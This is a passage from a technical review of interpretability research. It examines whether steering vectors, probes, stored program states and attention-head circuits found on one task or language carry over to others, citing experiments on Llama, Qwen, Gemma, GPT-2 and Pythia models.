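One is the agreement between training examples. Braun calculated the cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Suppose two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), and both differences have a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so the vector matches neither difference well. With (4, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is again (1, 0), which is the wrong direction for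 the second question.

Braun also measured how well the two classes were separated, by projecting the activations onto the line through the class averages and comparing the distance between the classes with the spread within them. Traits with better-separated classes were easier to steer reliably.

Braun's explanation is that adding one fixed vector is too simple for traits that the model doesn't represent linearly. If activations for a trait lie along a curve, the right direction depends on where the activation starts, and an average direction will suit only some inputs. This is plausible, but agreement would also be low if many questions were badly written, or if a dataset mixed two traits with different directions, a possibility Tan and colleagues raise. Grouping the questions by their activation differences and computing a vector for each group might distinguish these cases. There should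 be two reliable vectors if the dataset mixes two traits, a need for more and more groups if the activations lie along a curve, and no improvement on new questions if the original ones were badly written.

Braun also computed vectors for the same traits from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and traits that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others. So a low cosine similarity between a transferred vector and one computed in the new setting is only weak evidence that the transferred vector will fail. The same was true of sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma.

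### Using another language's vector

Researchers can vary how closely the new context is related to the old one by choosing different languages. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, a model is given six maths problems with solutions in English, then a question in another language. Adding a vector for that language to the activations, usually at the English examples, is meant to make the examples more useful. The method is scored by the share of correct answers, so it can succeed without changing the language the model writes in.

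The researchers tested 12 languages on Llama-3.1-8B. They then replaced each language's vector with one from another language or a random one, rescaled to the same length. They chose the nearest and farthest languages by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

| Vector | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the own vector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01 | | |
| Own language | 65.87 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
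| Nearest language | 63.59 | 2.58 | 0.53 |
| Random | 62.43 | 1.42 | 0.29 |
| Farthest language | 62.10 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

A distant language's vector keeps a fifth of the effect, but random vectors keep slightly more. The fifth is therefore not evidence that the vector transfers, even by moving the model away from English in general. With random vectors as the baseline, retention is 0.34 for the nearest language and −0.10 for the farthest.

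Random vectors may help here because the researchers searched 96 combinations of layer, strength and position for every vector, using separate questions, and left the model unsteered if nothing helped. This gave a random vector many chances to help and few to do harm.

The differences are also small. Judging by the accuracies, each language had 84 test questions, so the nearest language's lead over random vectors is about 12 correct answers out of 1,008. Results for single languages are even noisier. The Catalan and Galician vectors are almost parallel, yet Catalan's vector helped Galician three quarters as much as Galician's own vector did, while Galician's vector didn't help Catalan at all. Catalan's own vector added only four correct answers, so the asymmetry is probably due to chance. The effect of a language's own vector is more certain, averaging 5.29 points over three repetitions (95%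 confidence interval 3.04 to 7.77).

The same paper reports much better transfer between tasks, measured on Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors from a task about whether one sentence follows from another raised accuracy on the maths test from 73.64% to 77.04%, slightly above the 76.53% reached with the maths test's own vectors. On the sentence task, the maths vectors reached 75.96%, about the same as the task's own vectors (75.92%). Transfers to and from a second maths dataset were more variable.

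We would expect this if the vectors encode the language, since a language's vector should then help whatever the task. However, the comparison between tasks doesn't include random vectors or vectors from the wrong language, so even if two vectors help equally, part of their effect may be unrelated to language. In another test, vectors computed on a different maths dataset, with all settings also chosen on that dataset, raised accuracy from 63.5% to 65.9%. Using data from the test's own benchmark raised it to 67.9%. The first gain is only 55% of the second, though the paper describes it as nearly as much.

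In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to move activations the other way, from each language towards English. They also report better transfer between languages with similar representations. But they chose the pairs they show, such as Spanish and German or Japanese and Chinese, for their similarity, so these results give little evidence about distant languages. Their vectors worked best when the test questions resembled the training text, which again suggests that vectors encode something about the task or style along with the language.

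### Probes that transfer in only one direction

Even when two contexts are similar, transfer between them may not be equal in both directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind BiCo) gives a clear example. It compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains one prompt for each kind of refusal and a harmless, answerable control for each. For example, all four prompts might ask how to find a phone number, but for an invented person, a real private individual and two organisations that publish theirs.

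They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each with and without extra training on both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction as the mean difference in activations between refused prompts and controls. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79. At the same layer, probes trained on safety refusals had an accuracy of 0.80–0.86 on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58–0.63 on safety refusals, where chance is 0.5 in both cases. Compared with probes trained and tested on the same kind of refusal, the safety probes kept 66–80% of the above-chance accuracy and the knowledge probes kept 24–39%.

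Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Suppose the first number in an activation measures refusal in general and the second measures whether the prompt mentions something fictional. Answerable control prompts are at (0, 0), safety refusals at (1, 0) and knowledge refusals at (1, 3). A probe trained on safety refusals uses the first number with a cutoff of 0.5, and also classifies knowledge refusals correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals might use the first number plus three times the second. Knowledge refusals then score 10, so the cutoff would be about 5. Safety refusals score 1, so the probe misclassifies all of them as answerable.

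Son and colleagues similarly think that both kinds of refusal share a general component and that safety refusals depend on it more. But the example also shows that accuracy can exaggerate the asymmetry. The knowledge probe still scores every safety refusal above every control, so its AUROC would be perfect. Resetting the cutoff using a few safety prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the direction itself.

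The steering results differed from the probing results. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the harmless controls. The effect was large in the specially trained Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In that Llama, the knowledge direction increased refusals on both kinds of control, even though the knowledge probe had transferred badly. This fits the example, where adding (1, 3) raises the general refusal signal whatever it does to the second number. Between model families, probes had transferred better than steering vectors, so how well one transfers does not reliably predict how well the other will.

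### Moving a program from one prompt to another

A vector can also carry a task into a new prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd, Millicent Li and others took the outputs of certain attention heads on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They combined these outputs into a function vector, which could make the model perform the task in prompts without demonstrations.

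In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (October 2026), Christensen, Ray and colleagues moved a model's internal record of a computer program. Every prompt ended with the same closing instructions. After the model had processed a prompt, they blocked attention to the earlier part that specified the program, so the model had to rely on what it had stored at the closing instructions. Of the 26 models, those best at programming could often still write working code.

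In the main transfer experiment, a prompt shows one function written in one programming language. The researchers save the attention keys and values, the numbers that later tokens read through attention, from the prompt's last 39 tokens. They insert the saved keys and values into a prompt with no example, and only then ask for the function in a different language. The model's code has to pass six tests.

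The researchers used four functions on the digits of a number. Two are fairly ordinary, such as counting the distinct digits, and two are contrived, such as adding 1 to every digit before summing them. Ten languages give 90 pairs of donor and target language for each function. The researchers tried only the pairs in which the stored state had already produced working code in its original prompt.

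| Model | Pairs that worked in the original prompt (of 360) | Still worked after the move | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 93% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 98% |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 | 100% |

The same prompts never produced a correct program without a donor state, or with random noise of the same size added, so chance or a general disturbance can't explain the transfer. It is the strongest transfer between prompts so far. The percentages measure retention, meaning the state's success in a new prompt relative to its success in the old one, so they don't show how often moving a state works overall. As a share of all 360 pairs, success in the three transformer-based models ranges from 48% to 73%. Christensen and colleagues also selected these three because they were the best at working from the stored state. RWKV is a recurrent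 network, and its 307 pairs come from runs in which the example stayed available.

When the example was visible and the same language was requested, the models repeated the example word for word in 35 to 40 of 40 cases. After a move, most of the programs from the three transformers were correct, but these models repeated the example word for word at most once in 40 cases, so they weren't just reproducing a stored copy.

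A saved state contains far more numbers than a steering vector, and it comes from one particular prompt. Averaging states from several donor languages worked for 76 of 80 targets with the ordinary functions. But in Gemma-4-31B, the average state for the function that adds 1 to every digit produced a plain digit sum in all ten languages. Averaging preserved the familiar part of the computation but lost the unusual step of adding 1. A mean difference could lose details of a trait in the same way.

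Other experiments in the paper are closer to ordinary steering. To change a digit sum into a digit product in Java, Christensen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average states for these functions in other languages and added it to the model's state on the Java prompt. Edits like this generally had most of the effect of edits computed in Java. Changing the function and the language together also worked well, but changing the implementation strategy at the same time, for example from a loop to recursion, was much harder. The researchers think the success rate was high partly because the donor and recipient prompts used the same wording.

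Some edits also carried over traces of the source language. When a state for looping came from Haskell, Gemma wrote a Java program closer in style to Haskell than to the loop it writes when asked directly. Strategy may therefore have no direction completely independent of language.

### When later computation cancels the change

Later layers may counteract the change a steering vector makes to the activations. Suppose a vector raises the French score by 3, and a later attention head lowers it by 2 because it attends to "answer in English" in the prompt. A probe placed just after the intervention will detect the full change, but only a third of it will reach the output. If the prompt doesn't contain that instruction, the full change will reach the output.

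This kind of compensation requires the original information to remain available outside the edited activations. Christensen and colleagues' edits mostly failed for this reason in Mistral-Small-3.2. While the model could attend to the task description, the description influenced its output more than the edit did. Blocking that attention made the edits work better, but the model then wrote much worse code in general. Mistral apparently didn't store enough information about the program at the closing instructions, so it still depended on the description. Qwen3.6 also holds the description in a separate recurrent memory, so the researchers had to edit that too.

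They also trained two types of small transformer on artificial sequences in which several "languages" express the same "functions". One type could attend only to the last eight tokens, and the other could attend to everything. Both learned to predict the sequences about equally well. The researchers then blocked attention to the description and tried to set both the language and the function with edits. This worked in 99% of trials with the first type and 9% with the second. Even when given the right description, the second type succeeded only 8% of the time once it could no longer reread it. Training puts little pressure on a model that can reread the description to store the task anywhere else.

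A steering vector can also lose some of its effect without compensation, because the rescaling before each layer weakens a fixed vector more when the activation is already long. A vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10 but a quarter as long as one of length 20. To test for compensation, a researcher could steer the model while holding the outputs of later attention modules at their unsteered values. If the effect grows, those modules were cancelling part of it. Blocking attention to the description is a cruder version of this test because it also removes information the model needs.

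### Inputs on which a vector keeps its effect

In Tan and colleagues' tests, vectors that worked well on ordinary prompts usually still worked when a prompt explicitly asked for or against the trait, though their effect was smaller on average. The rank correlations between the two settings were 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Performance on the original inputs is therefore the best predictor of transfer in these studies. A vector whose training examples agree closely is a better candidate for reuse than one that works well on average but steers the model the wrong way on many questions.

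A steering vector is also more likely to work on a new prompt if the unsteered model behaves much as it did on the old one. In Tan and colleagues' data, relative steerability fell as the difference in unsteered behaviour grew, but the correlations were weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The same difference predicted the cosine similarity between the two prompts' native vectors much better, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour therefore tends to change the native direction too, even when the old direction still works. Vectors are least dependable on prompts where the model rarely shows the behaviour someone wants to steer it towards.

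Transfer also depends on what the vector encodes. A language vector can still work when the task changes but loses most of its specific effect when the language changes. A vector computed from multiple-choice answers may depend on the answer format, so it needs a separate test on open-ended questions. A vector is also likely to have more effect when the prompt contains no contrary instruction for the model to attend to. None of these properties predicts transfer well enough to replace a trial on a sample of the new inputs, with a random vector for comparison and a count of the inputs on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

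## Whether a circuit found on one task works on others

Researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow type of prompt. On other prompts, the same model might reuse that circuit, combine some of its parts in a new way, or use different parts altogether. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if every task had a separate circuit, a full list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

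### Three ways to measure reuse

The simplest measure is overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Two random selections of 10% of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

The second measure is recovery, which is how much of the full model's performance remains when the researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with ones that carry no information about the answer, such as averages. The third is damage, which is how much performance the model loses when the researcher switches the circuit off. Both measures test the circuit from the first task on prompts from the second.

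High overlap in components is weak evidence of reuse, because the same components can be connected differently. Suppose two circuits both contain heads A, B and C. In one, A sends a signal to B, which sends one to C. In the other, A and B both send signals directly to C. The circuits share all three components but only one of the three distinct connections between them, so overlap is 1.00 for components and 0.33 for connections.

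A signal can have different roles in different tasks, even when the connections are the same. Suppose component A marks repeated words and component B copies a word into the answer. A's mark might stop B from copying the repeated word in one task and cause B to copy it in another.

### Completing one task's circuit with another's

Something similar happens in GPT-2 Medium, where Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks. One was the indirect-object task that Tigges and colleagues studied in Pythia, in which the model must name Mary, not John, as the person who gets the drink. GPT-2 Medium uses much the same circuit. Some heads, which Merullo and colleagues call inhibition heads, turn attention away from the repeated name. A negative mover head also lowers that name's score.

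Each prompt in the coloured-objects task begins with a solved example. It might then describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to trace the coloured-objects circuit backwards from the answer. Mover heads copy a colour. Three "content gatherer" heads supply them with information about which object the question refers to, and earlier heads detect that an object word, such as "pencil", has appeared before. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

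The circuits for indirect objects and coloured objects contain 32 distinct heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, the three content gatherers are used only for coloured objects, and the three inhibition heads and the negative mover are used only for indirect objects. Both circuits detect a repetition and use it to decide what to copy, but the repetition marks the word to avoid in the indirect-object task and points to the answer in the coloured-objects task.

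To see whether any two tasks would overlap this much, Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for predicting a plausible end year for an event and for naming capital cities. Only 17–25% of the components in these circuits were also in the two main ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched only attention heads for the main circuits, while at least half of the components in each comparison circuit are MLP blocks. If only heads are counted, the overlap is 33–57%. The two main circuits still overlap more, since 25 of the 28 heads in the coloured-objects circuit are also in the indirect-object circuit.

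The three inhibition heads were also active on the coloured-objects task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore made them and the negative mover split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Negative mover only | 78.1 |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5 |
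| All four | 93.7 |

The adjustment caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours, so the model didn't become better at the task by itself. The negative mover's effect is unsurprising, because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

The better evidence comes from later layers, where the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours after the full adjustment and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. These changes are what we would expect from the indirect-object circuit, so the link from inhibition heads to mover heads seems to work in both tasks. Making random heads from the same layers attend to the wrong colours would show whether the effect depends on these particular heads.

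The two tasks' circuits overlapped less in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, several heads that were important for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on the coloured-objects task. The amount of overlap is therefore not enough to tell whether heads play similar roles in both tasks.

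### When a circuit beats the whole model

Recovery can also mislead. On the usual account, the indirect-object circuit finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, so it should fail if both names appear twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by adding sentences such as "Mary was happy" to the prompt and measuring the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

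| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the full model on prompts where it should have failed, because of how it was tested. On the original prompts, only the wrong name is repeated, so the circuit includes a path from that name's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from a second mention of the right name. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone, they therefore blocked the information that the right name was also repeated, and the circuit could suppress only the wrong one. In the full model, one inhibition head divided its attention between the two repeated names.

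Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. These contained every component of the original circuit, plus connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections was 92% when both names appeared twice and 85% when the right name appeared three times. The model does seem to reuse the circuit's parts, but the high recovery is not evidence of this, because the isolated circuit was solving an easier problem. Recovery far above 1 is a reason to check what the test has removed.

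### Components that every task needs

A component can be in two tasks' circuits because almost everything the model does depends on it. The usual control, removing random components, can't detect this, because removing a generally important component also does more damage than removing a random one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing circuits for other tasks.

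Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 40 points, removing random components lowers it by 5, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 38 on average. The addition circuit matters more to addition than random components do, but only 2 points of the damage are specific to it. Li and Subramani call this 2-point difference the specificity gap.

They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component affected the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They define "reuse" as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

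Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated importance separately for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. EAP-IG averages gradients at points between the original prompt and an altered one, while RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation.

| Units and method | Median reuse across examples (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
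| Large components, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Large components, RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

The large components were nearly the same from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neurons were much more specific to each task but varied between examples. Removing the few neurons that recurred usually did much more damage than removing random ones. On the indirect-object task, however, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

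The small gap for large components may be partly due to their size. One of the Gemma models has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a tenth of its components is about 23. With EAP-IG, more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. If a circuit contains about 20 of the 26 blocks, any two such circuits must share at least 14 blocks, and removing either circuit would probably ruin performance on most tasks. Such circuits also seem to leave too few blocks for a properly matched random control. A gap near zero would be more informative if the circuits were smaller and removing them did only moderate damage.

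Another test is less affected by this problem. Li and Subramani counted only the components that were in the circuit for every example of a task, then removed from the model those found in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this still damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing its components made it lose 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

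In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and 3 were attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token. These 17 components are unlikely to carry out a distinctive step that the six tasks have in common.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier findings of overlap, including the 78% between the indirect-object and coloured-object tasks, don't show whether two tasks share an algorithm or just depend on the same general parts. This is a fair objection to the percentage, but a weaker one to the experiment with the inhibition heads, because that tested a particular effect on the mover heads.

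The choice of method mattered too. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for large components, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from studies that used different methods could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

### Different circuits with the same function

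Different circuits can also reflect the same mechanism, because an automated search may pick different ones from the many that work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation within each model. Comparisons of circuits between separately trained models often omit this measurement.

They gave five Pythia models sequences of random words in which the opening words reappeared later. The model then had to repeat the word that had followed them the first time, a task that induction heads perform. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, plus a mixture. For each model and condition, they ran the circuit search three times, deleting connections that barely affected the output.

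The searches found different circuits for each band, but in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference came from variation between searches. Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 average for repeated searches on the same band.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 on the others. Connections specialised for that band should have helped the others much less. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the connections found in three or more conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

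The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92% of sequences with more common words right, but circuits found with more common words got only 72% of sequences with rarer words right. The researchers think this is because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed between word-frequency bands but worked across them, and the asymmetry mostly disappeared or reversed.

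The tests can detect real specialisation. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct interventions had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components, including connections that the search deleted. In the largest Pythia model, doing this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, from about 12%. So a study that reports high recovery when testing this way may have shown that the components matter, but not that the model uses the particular connections in the circuit diagram.

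All these conditions used the same task with different words, so a single mechanism is to be expected. The result doesn't imply that different tasks share a mechanism, but it makes the low reuse of neurons harder to interpret, since two examples could use different neurons that perform equivalent functions. Removing the neurons found for one example and testing the model on another would help to show whether the examples use equivalent neurons or separate mechanisms.

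### Testing a fixed set of heads on a new task

To show that a circuit's components matter on other tasks, a researcher has to test those same components there, because repeating the search on each task only shows whether it finds similar ones. Li, Khargonekar and Shen did this in October 2026 in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, mainly with the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

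The researchers first gave the model long sequences of the letters B and C and measured how the proportions of the letters changed its preference between "yes" and "no". Neither answer was correct, so the change was only a response to the evidence in the prompt. They tested attention heads by removing them and by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite proportions, then chose eight that strongly influenced the response.

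They then tested the heads on a task in ordinary language. The model read 16 reports about an item, such as that it was open or not closed, and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. The reports used the words for both states equally often, so counting those words couldn't give the answer. Without any intervention, the model was right 77.2% of the time.

| Eight heads removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
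|---|---|
| Chosen on the language task | 15.2 |
| Chosen on the letter sequences | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

Retention is (8.2 − 0.8)/(15.2 − 0.8), or 0.51, with the heads chosen on the language task as the native component and the random heads as the baseline. The transferred heads matter for the new task, but only about half as much as heads chosen for it. In a larger version of the experiment with three models, removing the transferred heads lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points.

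The heads' function is less clear. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh evidence or just help to write those two words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish between these possibilities. In another experiment, they chose heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then kept the same heads while changing the answers. Removing these heads eliminated 77% of the response with "yes" and "no" but only 38% with "cat" and "dog". Removing heads chosen specifically for "cat" and "dog" eliminated 64%. This suggests that part of what they found depends on the answer words.

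### The same sums in digits and words

A closer comparison changes the format of a problem but keeps the answer the same. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP units with the largest estimated effect on the model's own answer, right or wrong.

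| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 |

Two random selections of 1% would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. There were only 13 models, and both overlap and accuracy might simply increase with general ability.

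Comparisons between problems within one model avoid this difficulty. Answers in words were almost always wrong when the digit circuit contributed little to them, and more likely to be right, though not certain to be, when it contributed more. The circuit seems close to necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, perhaps because the model also has to read the words correctly and write the answer in the right form.

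Two further checks support this reading. Patching the digit circuit's activations confirmed that its causal effect predicted which problems the model solved. A circuit found on digit problems that the model got wrong didn't predict this, so the prediction seems to depend on finding units involved in successful arithmetic. de Varda and colleagues don't know what those units calculate. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success better than the circuit did in Spanish and Italian, and about as well in English.

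In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar evidence for grammar. In Gemma 2B, the circuits for subject-verb agreement were consistent between English and Spanish, and included a direction for singular and plural that worked in both languages. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Ferrando and Costa-jussà searched only once per language and didn't test the individual connections. A shared direction is still more informative than overlap between whole components, because it shows what information the two circuits have in common.

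### What separates shared function from general importance

Components shared by two tasks serve the same function in both if changing them has the same predictable effect in each. Mover heads were predicted to attend less to whatever the inhibition heads attended to, and they did so with colours, as they had with names. The shared components should also matter more for these tasks than for unrelated ones. Suppose that removing eight shared heads lowers the scores on two similar tasks by 30 points each. If the score on an unrelated task falls by 29 points, the heads are generally important, but if it falls by only 3, they probably do something that the two similar tasks share.

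The most useful control is therefore to remove the same components during unrelated tasks, as well as to remove other tasks' circuits and matched random components during the original task. The unrelated tasks need to be about as difficult as the original, so that removing the components could do similar damage. They also need to vary the answer format separately from the computation. For the heads found with the letter sequences, one comparison could be a yes/no task with no evidence to weigh, and another could require weighing evidence but use a different pair of answer words. Removing heads that weigh evidence should mainly impair the second task, while removing heads that write "yes" and "no" should mainly impair the first.
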